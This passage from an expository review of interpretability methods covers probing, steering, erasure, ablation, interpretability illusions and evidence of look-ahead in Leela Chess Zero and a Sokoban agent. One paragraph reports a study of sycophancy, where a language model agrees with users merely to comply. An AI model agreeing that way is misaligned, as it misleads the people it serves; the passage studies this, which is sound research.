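Removing one direction is often not enough, because a new probe may find the same concept along another. In amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2021, the researcher fits a linear probe, removes its direction from the activations, and repeats until linear probes can no longer detect the concept. The remaining layers then run on the edited activations, and any loss of performance suggests that the network used what the researcher removed. A later method, LEACE, calculates in one step the smallest change that prevents linear probes from detecting the concept.

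Erasure doesn't solve the problem of correlated features. In the earlier invented example, the king-safety probe was detecting material, so erasing its direction would remove information about material. The network would probably play worse, and the researcher might conclude that it had been using king safety.

Steering adds a direction instead of removing one:

a′ = a + αv

where α sets the strength of the push. It tests whether the push is sufficient to change the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues argue that success shows only that the direction gives some control over the output. The network might never produce the behaviour that way by itself.

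A null result can also have several explanations:

| Intervention | Question it tests | Why the result might be null even if the feature matters |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Are these activations sufficient to restore the behaviour? | The behaviour also needs other components that are still corrupted |
| Noising or ablation | Are they necessary to maintain it? | Another component can do the same job |
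| Erasure | Does the behaviour need what linear probes can read about the concept here? | The network also stores the concept nonlinearly, or computes it again later |
| Steering | Is a push along this direction sufficient to change the behaviour? | The push is too weak, in the wrong layer or in the wrong direction |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) looks for a pattern of results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effects carry over to new examples. Joshi and colleagues are stricter about necessity. They treat it as a counterfactual claim, which average effects cannot establish, but they endorse testing in both directions as a practical step.

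### Features that are readable but do not steer

The Pythia language models are useful for comparing probing with steering because their developers released copies saved at many points in training. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) examined six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training each. Xun fitted linear probes on four kinds of controlled question-answering task, then added each probe's direction to the activations and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct answer. Xun compared this change with the effect of adding random directions of the same length.

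The probes worked almost perfectly from the first checkpoint, at 1,000 training steps. Their ranking score, the chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one, was at least 0.990 for every model size. Steering did no better or worse than steering in random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations. It made the answers worse in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and better in one.

At Xun's threshold, about two of the 48 results would stand out by chance, so the single success may well be noise, as Xun accepts. The four harmful results are harder to dismiss because they all came early and in the same direction.

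The null results are weaker evidence for the largest models. The most that any standard-strength push in the study changed the gap between the network's raw scores for the correct answer and its nearest rival was 0.016. The measurement noise was about 0.029 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 for the largest, so the experiment could have missed a 0.016 change in either. Xun also edited only one place in the network at a time. A replication on two sizes of another model family, OLMo-2, supported the same conclusion, but it counted as "weak" under rules fixed before the experiment.

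Xun concludes that networks form representations well before they learn to use them. This may be right for the early checkpoints, where the larger models' own answers were barely better than chance. It is less convincing at the end of training, when the largest model's answers reached a ranking score of 0.909. By then the network could somehow get the answer to its output, but pushing along the probe's direction did not affect that output.

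Another possibility is that a probe's weights are the wrong direction to push. Suppose, to take an invented case, that two activations carry a feature y and some unrelated variation n:

a₁ = y + n
a₂ = n

Suppose two activations are a₁ = y + n and a₂ = n, where y is the feature and n is unrelated variation. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers y perfectly by subtracting n. If the next layer computes a₁ + a₂, the result is y + 2n, which depends on y. Steering along (1, −1) doesn't change this sum, because it raises one activation by as much as it lowers the other. Steering along (1, 0), the direction in which y moves the activations, does change the sum, even though (1, 0) makes a worse probe because its output is y + n. Steering along the best probe direction can therefore give a null result even when the network uses the feature.

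*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, in real language models, the directions that best distinguished true from false answers had ranking scores of about 0.96 but steered weakly. In Google's Gemma, the difference between the average activations of the two classes was nearly useless as a probe, scoring 0.596 where guessing gives 0.5, yet steering along it changed the model's behaviour.

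*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that have a strong effect on later layers. These probes steered much better than ordinary ones and detected the concept nearly as well, so I think at least part of the Pythia result comes from the choice of direction. Repeating Xun's experiment with restricted probes would help test this.

A probe may also combine features that the network uses with others that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which is trained without labels to reconstruct them from a few features in a large dictionary. The features that the probe weighted most overlapped only weakly with those that most affected the output. Ablating the shared features flipped the model's answers much more often than ablating the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

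*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports directions that steer a language model even where the logit lens cannot decode them. The logit lens reads intermediate activations through the network's output layer. An intervention is therefore still worth running when a readout fails.

### Edits that change more than one thing

Kees and janus objected to interventions because features depend on one another. Suppose a researcher wants to make a chess network treat an exposed king as safe. The network may separately represent the open file in front of the king, the enemy rook on that file and the threat of mate. If the researcher changes only the king-safety feature, the network will represent the king as both safe and about to be mated. No real position looks like this, so it is hard to say what the network should do, or what it would mean if it did something else.

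Two concepts' directions may overlap even if the concepts are logically independent. Suppose later layers read king safety from two activations with weights (1, 0) and material with weights (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) raises the king-safety reading by 1 and the material reading by 0.6. If the network then changes its move, either increase could be responsible. Adding (1, −0.75) instead raises the king-safety reading by 1 and leaves the material reading unchanged. A forum comment, *the best vector for probing is not the best vector for steering*, recommends making this kind of correction by choosing a steering direction at right angles to the directions that read every other feature, but nobody has a complete list of those features for a chess network.

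*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) examined a language model that sometimes agreed with users because they were right and sometimes merely to comply. The two kinds of agreement occupied distinct parts of the activations, so they could be read separately. But a steering direction computed from both together couldn't change one without changing the other. The paper leaves open whether smaller edits, such as changes to single attention heads, could change one kind alone.

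*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied language models answering medical questions and found that about 88 per cent of the signal associated with one kind of failure was shared with computation needed for the task. Erasing the signal with LEACE lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. This suggests that the network used something the researchers erased, and the paper argues that it rules out a purely correlational explanation of its probe's result. But the network may have used a correlated feature instead. Similarly, erasing what a probe identifies as king safety could make a chess network play worse because it also removes a correlated feature that the network uses.

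### Activations the network never meets

Setting a component's activations to zero may give them a value that the component never produces. According to the software library *reward-lens* (2026), zero ablation takes a network outside its normal range by construction. Replacing activations with their average has a milder version of the same problem. If a feature is +1 when the white king has castled on one side and −1 when it has castled on the other, the average might be 0, which corresponds to neither case.

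Patching uses activations from a real run, which usually keeps the network closer to normal, but it can still create impossible combinations of activations. If we patch one square in the fork example, one part of the network may represent that the pawn guards the landing square while another part represents that it doesn't.

If an ablation makes a chess network play worse, the ablated component may have been doing search, or the edit may have pushed the later layers into a range where they don't work properly. If the network instead switches to a particular move that the researcher predicted, the evidence is stronger, since damage is unlikely to produce that move across many positions.

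### Backup components

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because another component may compensate for its loss. GPT-2, an early language model, can complete a sentence that mentions Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Some of its attention heads, the units that move information between words, copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. When researchers ablated one of these heads, another head that normally contributed little took over.

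Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup components restored about 70 per cent of an ablated head's contribution. At that rate, ablating a head that added 10 points to the correct name's score would lower the score by only 3. A drop this size is usually still visible, but it understates the head's normal contribution.

Backup mechanisms are a particular concern when testing for search, because a chess network could find the same move by search and by a heuristic. Ablating the search would have no effect in positions where the heuristic alone is enough to find the move. The experiment therefore needs positions where the obvious heuristic gives the wrong move.

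### Changing behaviour through an unused pathway

Researchers often don't know which direction carries a feature, so they train one to have the effect they want. This can produce a direction that controls the behaviour but isn't part of how the network normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that has three hidden units and simply copies its input x:

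h = (x, 0, x)
output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so the input affects the output only through the third.

Take an input of 1, with hidden activations (1, 0, 1), and patch in information from an input of 5, with activations (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But patching along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which ignores the third unit altogether, gives the same output. The two inputs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0):

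h = (3, 2, 1)
output = 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

The difference in the disconnected first unit activates the dormant second unit. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that these two units carry the input to the output, though they normally contribute nothing.

Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real case in GPT-2, on a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. They trained a direction inside one block of layer 8 to carry the positions of the names. Patching along it removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the correct name, but patching the entire block strengthened that preference by 8 per cent. When they kept only the part of the direction that could affect the block's output, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction trained in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same check, going from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent.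 An effect above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, they apply it to the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Keeping only the part of that direction that can affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that part gives 1.8 instead of 5.

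This figure depends on whether the remaining vector is rescaled. Wu and colleagues leave it at its reduced length, whereas patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. After rescaling, the output is 5, but the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, because only one direction in this small network reaches the output. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the genuine direction's output. So the check can't separate the two directions in the toy network with or without rescaling, and Wu and colleagues are right to doubt it there.

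Their other main objection is that the GPT-2 direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this signal, so a component that shifts half the preference matters even if it seldom flips the answer on its own.

Wu and colleagues also disagree with Makelov and colleagues on a deeper question, whether "illusion" is the right word. Wu and colleagues see these pathways as facts about how networks distribute information, and both groups recognise that the toy network's activations have more than one valid description. I find the comparison with the whole block more persuasive than the check. If the block normally passed on the names' positions, replacing all its activations should have had some effect, unless two effects inside it cancelled out. Makelov and colleagues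 think such cancellation is possible but unlikely to be common.

A researcher looking for search might train a direction until patching it changes the chosen move, and then label it "the candidate move". The label may be wrong, because patching the direction could change the move even if the network never compares candidates.

### Mappings that fit almost any algorithm

Interventions can also test whether a network implements a whole algorithm. The researcher writes down a simple procedure, maps each of its variables to part of the network's activations, and swaps corresponding values in both. If the swaps consistently change both outputs in the same way, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network.

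In one test problem, a network receives four items and must decide whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. A natural procedure checks each pair and then compares the results. If the first pair matches in one input but not in another, swapping that pair's result between the two inputs should reverse the procedure's answer. The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network and counts how often the network's answer agrees with the procedure's.

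*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that this test becomes meaningless if the mapping can be any reversible function, because every algorithm then fits every network. The proof relies on five assumptions, including that each layer preserves all the information in the input, that each layer could produce any output given suitable activations, and that the network solves the task.

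The experiments went further than the proof by finding good fits in networks that couldn't do the task. A flexible mapping reached over 80 per cent agreement on the matching problem in a small network with random weights. It reached 100 per cent on the task with the names in language models with random weights.

The mapping can achieve this fit by doing the computation itself, much as an oversized probe does. Testing on new examples may not reveal the problem. The proof doesn't cover new examples, but in the experiments the mappings still fit held-out data.

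Restricting the mapping to linear functions helps. On the names task, linear mappings came close to perfect agreement only in the fully trained network. But the restriction assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. A sufficiently flexible mapping could match a tree-search algorithm to a network that only follows heuristics. Fitting the same kind of mapping to a network with random weights is a useful control.

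### What an intervention on search should predict

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* shows that an inadequate test can look convincing. It studies the 270-million-parameter version of Ruoss and colleagues' chess network. A linear probe detected absolute pins, meaning pins against the king, much better than probes on the raw board or an untrained network. Patching along the pin direction changed the network's estimate of how good moves were. However, patching along a direction for the broader pattern of a king lined up with a rook, bishop or queen had a larger effect, even though the two directions were nearly at right angles. These findings about the broader pattern would matter little if patching along the pin direction had produced the right moves, but it rarely changed the network's recommended move.

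A better experiment on search would fix its predictions before making the edit. Suppose the hypothesis is that a chess network scores two candidate moves by the positions they lead to, and plays the one with the higher score. A researcher who thinks they have found those scores should predict:

- Which output changes. Raising the second move's score should make the network play that particular move. A change in its estimated chance of winning is not enough.
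- In which direction, and when. The choice should switch once the second score overtakes the first, and not before. Raising the score of the move that is already ahead should not change the choice.
- On which inputs. A small edit should switch the move when the scores are close, but not when they are far apart. If there is only one legal move, no edit should change it.

These predictions could also hold if the two scores came from heuristics about the current board. To test whether the network evaluates consequences, the researcher would also need to edit its representation of future positions. For example, suppose the opponent has a reply that refutes the first move but doesn't affect the second. Removing that reply from the network's representation should raise the first move's score and leave the second's unchanged. The researcher should measure raw scores rather than probabilities, because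 probabilities must add up to one, so raising one move's probability lowers the others even if the network never compared them.

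## Look-ahead in a chess network

Three studies have used probes and interventions on the policy network of Leela Chess Zero. They start from evidence that researchers can decode future moves from the network's activations, and provide partial evidence that it searches.

Jenner and colleagues started by guessing that Leela might store information about a future move on the squares where that move starts and ends. Leela scores each move using only the final activations on that move's two squares, and earlier layers might work the same way. The guess gave the researchers specific squares to examine, but their experiments could miss a future move that Leela represents in some other way.

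### How the researchers chose positions

The positions came from about 900,000 puzzles on Lichess. Each puzzle has one winning move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. The studies count each side's turn as a separate move, so the second move is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's follow-up. In the example Jenner and colleagues use throughout, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates with a rook move to h4.

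Easy puzzles would be a poor test of look-ahead because a heuristic could solve them. To find hard ones, the researchers used a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters compared with 109 million in the network under study. They dropped every puzzle in which the weak network gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10 per cent. They also dropped puzzles in which the strong network gave any of those moves less than 50 per cent, since there is no obvious reason to expect a network that misses the winning line to represent it. Finally, they kept only puzzles in which the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that the lines were close to forced. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

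Patching needs a second version of each position. The researchers generated a few hundred small changes per puzzle, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece to an empty square. They kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10 per cent but hardly lowered the weak network's, and chose the one that altered the weak network's output least. An enemy pawn that attacks the landing square would usually fail this test, because the weak network responds to it too.

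This selection makes look-ahead easier to find if it exists, but the larger network, with 280 times as many parameters, may solve harder puzzles because it has learned more patterns. The choice of changes may also introduce a bias. Blocking the rook's path, for example, inconspicuously spoils a sacrifice by spoiling the follow-up. Any network that handles both versions correctly must then respond to something connected with the third move, whether it looks ahead or recognises a mating pattern.

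### Patching the square of a future move

The researchers ran Leela on the original position and copied in activations from the altered position, one square and one layer at a time. They measured how much each substitution lowered the log odds of the winning move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is Leela's probability for that move.

In early layers, patching the altered square had the largest effect, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers, patching the first move's target square had the largest effect, because Leela uses that square to compute the move's score. In the layers between, patching the third move's target square had an unusually large effect. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50 to 13 per cent.

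For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle, which averaged only 0.55. This is a demanding comparison because it sets the effect of one square, chosen in advance, against the largest of 61 effects.

The result shows that Leela uses information stored at the third move's target square, but not what that information is. A heuristic might mark h4 as a square from which a rook would give mate if a file opened, and the mark might raise the score of the knight sacrifice. Leela networks do seem to learn marks of roughly this kind. In one of the first layers of a newer Leela network, Lin and colleagues found a feature that responds to squares where the opponent's queen threatens immediate checkmate. About two thirds of the activations they checked matched this description. By that layer, the network has done little computation that could amount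 to following a line of play.

Patching the target square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply does not make the first move worse.

### Attention heads that connect the moves

If Leela looks ahead, information about the third move has to reach the first move's square before it can affect the choice. Jenner and colleagues looked for this transfer by patching each of the network's 360 attention heads. Patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

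An attention head has a weight for every ordered pair of squares, 4,096 in all, which controls how much information passes from one square to the other. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one from the third move's target to the first move's target. When the researchers set this weight to zero, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A fall of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

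One number out of about 1.5 million can have a remarkably large effect. But in most puzzles the effect was smaller than 1.5, so Leela must often have other ways to find the move. A look-ahead algorithm would need this link from h4 back to g6, but so would a heuristic that detects a sacrifice on one square and a mate on another.

The researchers also tested whether Leela computes the consequences of the third move. They identified 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. A "rook head", for example, mostly links squares that a rook could travel between. If the third move puts a rook on h4, these heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would then attack.

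This test used puzzles whose winning line continues past the third move. The researchers blocked information leaving the third move's target square in the attention heads that matched the moving piece. They left the link to the piece's source square intact so that Leela could still represent the move. The log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. Blocking heads for the other piece types had little effect, as did blocking information from a random square.

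This result is harder to explain if Leela only marks h4 as tactically important, because blocking knight heads should then do about as much damage as blocking rook heads. The result suggests that Leela computes what a rook would do from a square it has not yet reached. A heuristic about squares two rook moves apart might produce the same result, but that heuristic would already perform part of the look-ahead computation.

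### What the probe adds

The design of the probe came from L12H12, which compares the activations on pairs of squares. Let a₁ be the activations on the first move's target square and a_y those on any other square y. The probe computes

score(y) = (U a_y) · (V a₁)

and turns the scores into probabilities. U and V are learned matrices, each of which reduces 768 activations to 32 numbers, and the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each square's activations separately. A second probe of the same form predicts the source square from the target.

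The researchers trained the probe on 70 per cent of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. After layer 12, it identified the third move's target square 92 per cent of the time. The same probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of Leela with random weights.

On its own, this would be weak evidence of look-ahead. Heuristics alone, like the fork detector in the earlier example, could make the future move readable in a trained network but not in a random one. A better comparison would be a well-trained chess network known not to look ahead, if researchers could find one.

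The difficulty of the third move also matters, but accounts differ on whether the puzzles were selected for it. Jenner and colleagues say the weak network had to miss every one of the player's moves. Cruz and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which both build on the published code, describe a 5 per cent limit on the first move only. If they are right, even the weak network might find some of the third moves, such as an immediate checkmate, once the position arose.

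Patching shows that Leela uses the activations on a particular square, and the probe shows that activations there identify the future move. Together they support the first two of the four claims set out earlier, that researchers can decode future moves and that the network uses them. The evidence for the second claim is strong but incomplete. The interventions made Leela less likely to play the winning move. A stricter test would replace one future move with another in the activations and check whether Leela switched to the first move that prepares the new one. Jenner and colleagues did not test the other two claims, about comparing lines of play and choosing between them.

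### Sacrifices and other kinds of puzzle

In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. Sacrifices are probably harder for the weak network to find, so the selection favoured them.

When Jenner and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the effects were generally much weaker in the puzzles where the squares differed, but most kept the same pattern, including the importance of the third move's target. The exception was L12H12, where removing the single weight did less in these puzzles than removing the other 4,095. So the bias towards sacrifices doesn't account for the main patching result, but it makes L12H12 look more general than it is.

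Cruz examined this more closely by sorting puzzles according to their moves' target squares. Moves to the same square share a number, and each new square gets the next number. For instance, a sacrifice, a capture on the same square and a follow-up elsewhere form the pattern 112. Three moves to three different squares form the pattern 123.

Patching L12H12 had the largest effect in type-112 puzzles, where it lowered the log odds by 0.73. No head had a strong effect in type-123 puzzles, or in type-122 puzzles, where the player's follow-up lands on the same square as the opponent's reply. L12H12 also had a larger effect in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17 had a larger effect in longer lines that don't. Leela therefore seems to have several specialised mechanisms. These could be a set of learned tactical rules or a look-ahead procedure that training assembled from useful parts.

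### Longer lines

Cruz also looked for moves further ahead. In most kinds of five-move puzzle, patching the target square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect. The effect was strongest in the pattern 11223 and barely visible in 11233.

These two cases fit a regularity that also holds for the third move. A future square tends to matter most when the two moves just before it share a square, less when all three squares differ, and least when the player's move lands where the opponent has just moved. Cruz infers from this that Leela uses similar mechanisms at different depths. That seems reasonable, because we wouldn't expect separate rules for the third and fifth moves to produce the same order. One exception is the pattern 12334, where L12H12 carries information from the third move, although Cruz's hypothesis predicts that it should come mainly from the fifth.

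The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker. Because long lines are rare, Cruz chose the puzzles less strictly, allowing the weak network to give the first move a probability of up to 20 per cent. This produced about 2,200 puzzles. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. Cruz concludes that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead, but the results support seven moves only marginally, though they support five fairly well.

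Cruz's probes could also identify the opponent's future moves, but patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of the player's moves. Leela may use this information in a way that patching one square at a time doesn't reveal, or it may not use it at all.

### Two lines of play

Cruz tested whether Leela considers alternatives by using puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. Both moves had to lead to a clear line of three moves. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and the winning line could not end in checkmate, since Leela seems to handle mates differently. Of about four million puzzles, 609 met these conditions. Cruz's reported results come from four groups of 36 to 111 puzzles each.

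Patching the square of the third move in one of the two lines often made Leela more likely to play the first move of the other. We would expect this if Leela scored each first move by what it leads to. It is also the most direct evidence in these studies for the third claim, that the network represents several options and evaluates each.

However, an increase in A's probability doesn't show that Leela compared A with B. Suppose that A and B each have a 40 per cent probability, and that patching lowers B's raw score by 1 without changing any other score. A's probability then rises to 54 per cent because the probabilities have to add up to one. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that Leela represents something about the later moves of both lines, and that each line's later move supports its own first move.

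Other evidence suggests that Leela processes candidate moves separately. Cruz found that L12H12 linked the third move to the first within each line, but found little sign of links between lines. Lin and colleagues used a different method on the newer network to trace which features contribute to each candidate move. They found that the pathways for different moves were largely parallel, and that information gradually gathered on each move's source and target squares.

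If so, the network may compare the alternatives only at the output, where the highest-scoring move is chosen. That could still count as search if the scores come from evaluating where the moves lead and not only from recognising promising patterns. Cruz's patching results suggest that the scores do reflect such evaluation in some positions, but the samples are small and nobody has identified an internal score for the positions at the end of each line.

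Another of Cruz's experiments points towards pattern recognition. The database contained no puzzles in which the top two first moves were both sacrifices leading to checkmate on the third move, so Cruz constructed a few by hand. In these positions, L12H12 also linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other. Cruz suggests this may reflect a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. A simpler explanation is that the head connects sacrifice squares with mating squares without tracking which ones belong together. Cruz accepts that the study cannot establish whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

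### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, so they could not tell whether the network also looks ahead when it plays the wrong move. Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek investigate this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They adapt the logit lens to read a preferred move from every layer of Leela. For each layer, they switch off what the later layers would add, keep those layers' rescaling steps, and pass the result to the policy output.

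In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the end. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles". They found 8,648 using nearly the same selection rules as before, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. In one, the winning move sacrifices a rook with a capture on g4. The move's probability reached 88 per cent in layer 10 but ended at 12 per cent, behind two safer rook moves.

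An intermediate layer might rank the right move first by luck. More than three quarters of the winning moves in forgotten puzzles are captures, and a similar share are checks, so a layer that crudely ranked captures and checks highly would sometimes rank the winning move first. This probably explains some cases. But in 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the network's last attention step, and only the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, displaced it.

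Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments. In 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for patching, the third move's square had a larger effect than 95 per cent of random squares. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. Part of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves, because the probe also did worse on the forgotten puzzles when it was used on a random network.

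They also tested whether look-ahead was responsible for the intermediate solution. They took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the winning move was on top in the next-to-last layer, and removed weights from L12H12:

| Weights removed from L12H12 | Winning move loses top place | Its log odds fall by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Third move's target to first move's target | 29.9% | 14.7% |
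| All 4,095 others | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| The largest of the others | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The controls matter because the winning move was often only narrowly ahead, so even an unrelated edit could displace it. Also removing the corresponding weight in another head, L13H3, raised the first figure to 44.4 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for a matched control.

This is good evidence that look-ahead produced the intermediate solution in a substantial share of these puzzles. The researchers regard the percentages as lower bounds because information about the third move can also travel by other routes. They are probably right, but in the remaining puzzles a heuristic could have found the winning move while look-ahead was also running. The results are therefore stronger evidence that look-ahead is usually present in forgotten puzzles than that it usually finds the solution.

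### Why the final layers reject the move

In 87.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, but Leela usually plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe moves. To measure this, they calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change, on average, the Stockfish scores for king safety and threats, which the AlphaZero study had used as probe labels. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers gave increasing weight to protecting the player's king and reducing the opponent's threats.

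They then steered Leela in the opposite direction. The most effective edit, in layer 13, made the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. With this edit, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same setting but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Steering in random directions helped much less.

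So a preference for safety does seem to keep Leela from playing many of these moves. It is less clear that the edit works by letting Leela play a solution that look-ahead has already found. In the general set, the edited network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles for which the lens had shown no solution at any layer. The edit could instead be pushing Leela towards bolder play, which would help with puzzles in general because their winning moves are often sacrifices. The researchers describe the steering as a proof of concept and have not worked out how the network implements the preference.

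Leela's preference for safe moves is more likely a habit carried over from ordinary games, where it helps, than something it learned from training on positions like these. Its policy learns to imitate the results of tree search. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of visits went to the winning move, so training on these positions would have taught Leela to play the sacrifice.

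In the "forgotten puzzles", look-ahead brought the right move to the top in an intermediate layer of Leela, but the network did not evaluate the position as won. Its value output, which estimates the result of the game, gave these positions an average winning chance of only 21.6 per cent, compared with 63.0 per cent for solved puzzles. After the winning move, the average rose to 75.6 per cent.

### What puzzle selection hides

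Forgotten puzzles show that a mechanism can affect the output without determining it. Cutting the link between the third and first moves makes the winning move less likely, so Leela uses the future move in the sense of the second claim, but it still plays a different move. A researcher who found this link and assumed that it determined the choice would predict Leela's move incorrectly, while one who looked only at the chosen move might conclude that Leela had not looked ahead. Sandmann and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares lines, but their result shows why the fourth claim, that the evaluation determines the output, needs separate evidence.

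The original selection of puzzles hid this problem. When researchers keep only solved puzzles, the move that look-ahead supports is always the move that Leela plays, so they cannot tell whether look-ahead caused Leela to choose that move or only pointed to the same move as the actual cause. Adding forgotten puzzles provides cases where the two moves differ, but it also requires that the solution appear in some intermediate layer.

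All of these experiments also use tactical puzzles with one clearly best move. Most positions in a game are not like this, and Jenner and colleagues explicitly do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. The share of puzzles in which an intervention works therefore does not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play, or how much of its playing strength depends on looking ahead.

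## Planning in a Sokoban agent and search in small transformers

The Leela experiments found parts of a look-ahead mechanism but did not explain how the whole network chooses a move. Other researchers have tried to reconstruct the full algorithms of much smaller networks that perform simpler tasks. The most detailed reconstruction so far is of an agent that plays Sokoban.

In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a neural network design for such games called the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). It is trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which means it learns from rewards and has no built-in model of what its moves will do. Guez and colleagues still suspected that it planned, partly because it solved more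 puzzles when it had extra time before its first move.

### Two concepts, one square at a time

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent on an 8-by-8 board. Each of its three layers keeps 32 activations for every square, so information about a square is likely to be stored at that square. The researchers guessed that the agent would plan using two concepts, each of which gives every square one of five labels (up, down, left, right or never):

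- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't step there again.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't.

These labels describe what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after the episode ended. They trained linear probes to predict the labels from one square's activations in one layer. Each probe has 160 weights, 32 for each of the five labels, so it has little capacity to work out a plan by itself.

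Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always guessing it. The researchers therefore used a score that gives all five labels equal weight. The probes scored far higher than similar probes applied to the raw board.

This baseline is weak for one-square probes, because a raw square contains no information about its surroundings. Using three-by-three patches improved the baseline considerably but hardly improved the probes on the agent's activations. This suggests that the agent had already brought the relevant information from elsewhere on the board to each square. It does not rule out that the probes detect a correlated feature, such as a box in line with a target.

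### Plans that form and change

Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows, which usually joined into paths from boxes to targets. The agent runs through its layers three times before each move, and the arrows changed from one run to the next. Some paths grew forward from boxes, others grew backward from targets, and several could grow at once. The researchers therefore say the agent's algorithm resembles "parallelized bidirectional search".

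In one level, the arrows first led a box down a corridor to a nearby target. The box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few runs, the arrows switched to a longer route that left the level solvable. Bush and colleagues interpret this as the agent evaluating a plan and rejecting it. Alternatively, information about the corridor may have taken several runs to reach the relevant squares, without the agent ever evaluating the first route as a whole.

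They also found evidence that the plans improve with more computation. They made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers, and the probes became better at predicting its later moves. The probes also began to detect the two concepts at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra time. Both results are consistent with search, but they could also come from a set of heuristics that gradually converged on an answer.

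The evidence for bidirectional search and for evaluation is qualitative and comes from examples, many of them in levels the researchers designed to make plans easy to see. The arrows also show only one direction per square, so they can't be used to tell whether the agent represented a second route and compared it with the first.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route, and tried to make the agent take the long one. In one set the agent had to walk to another part of the board, and in the other it had to push a box to a target. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

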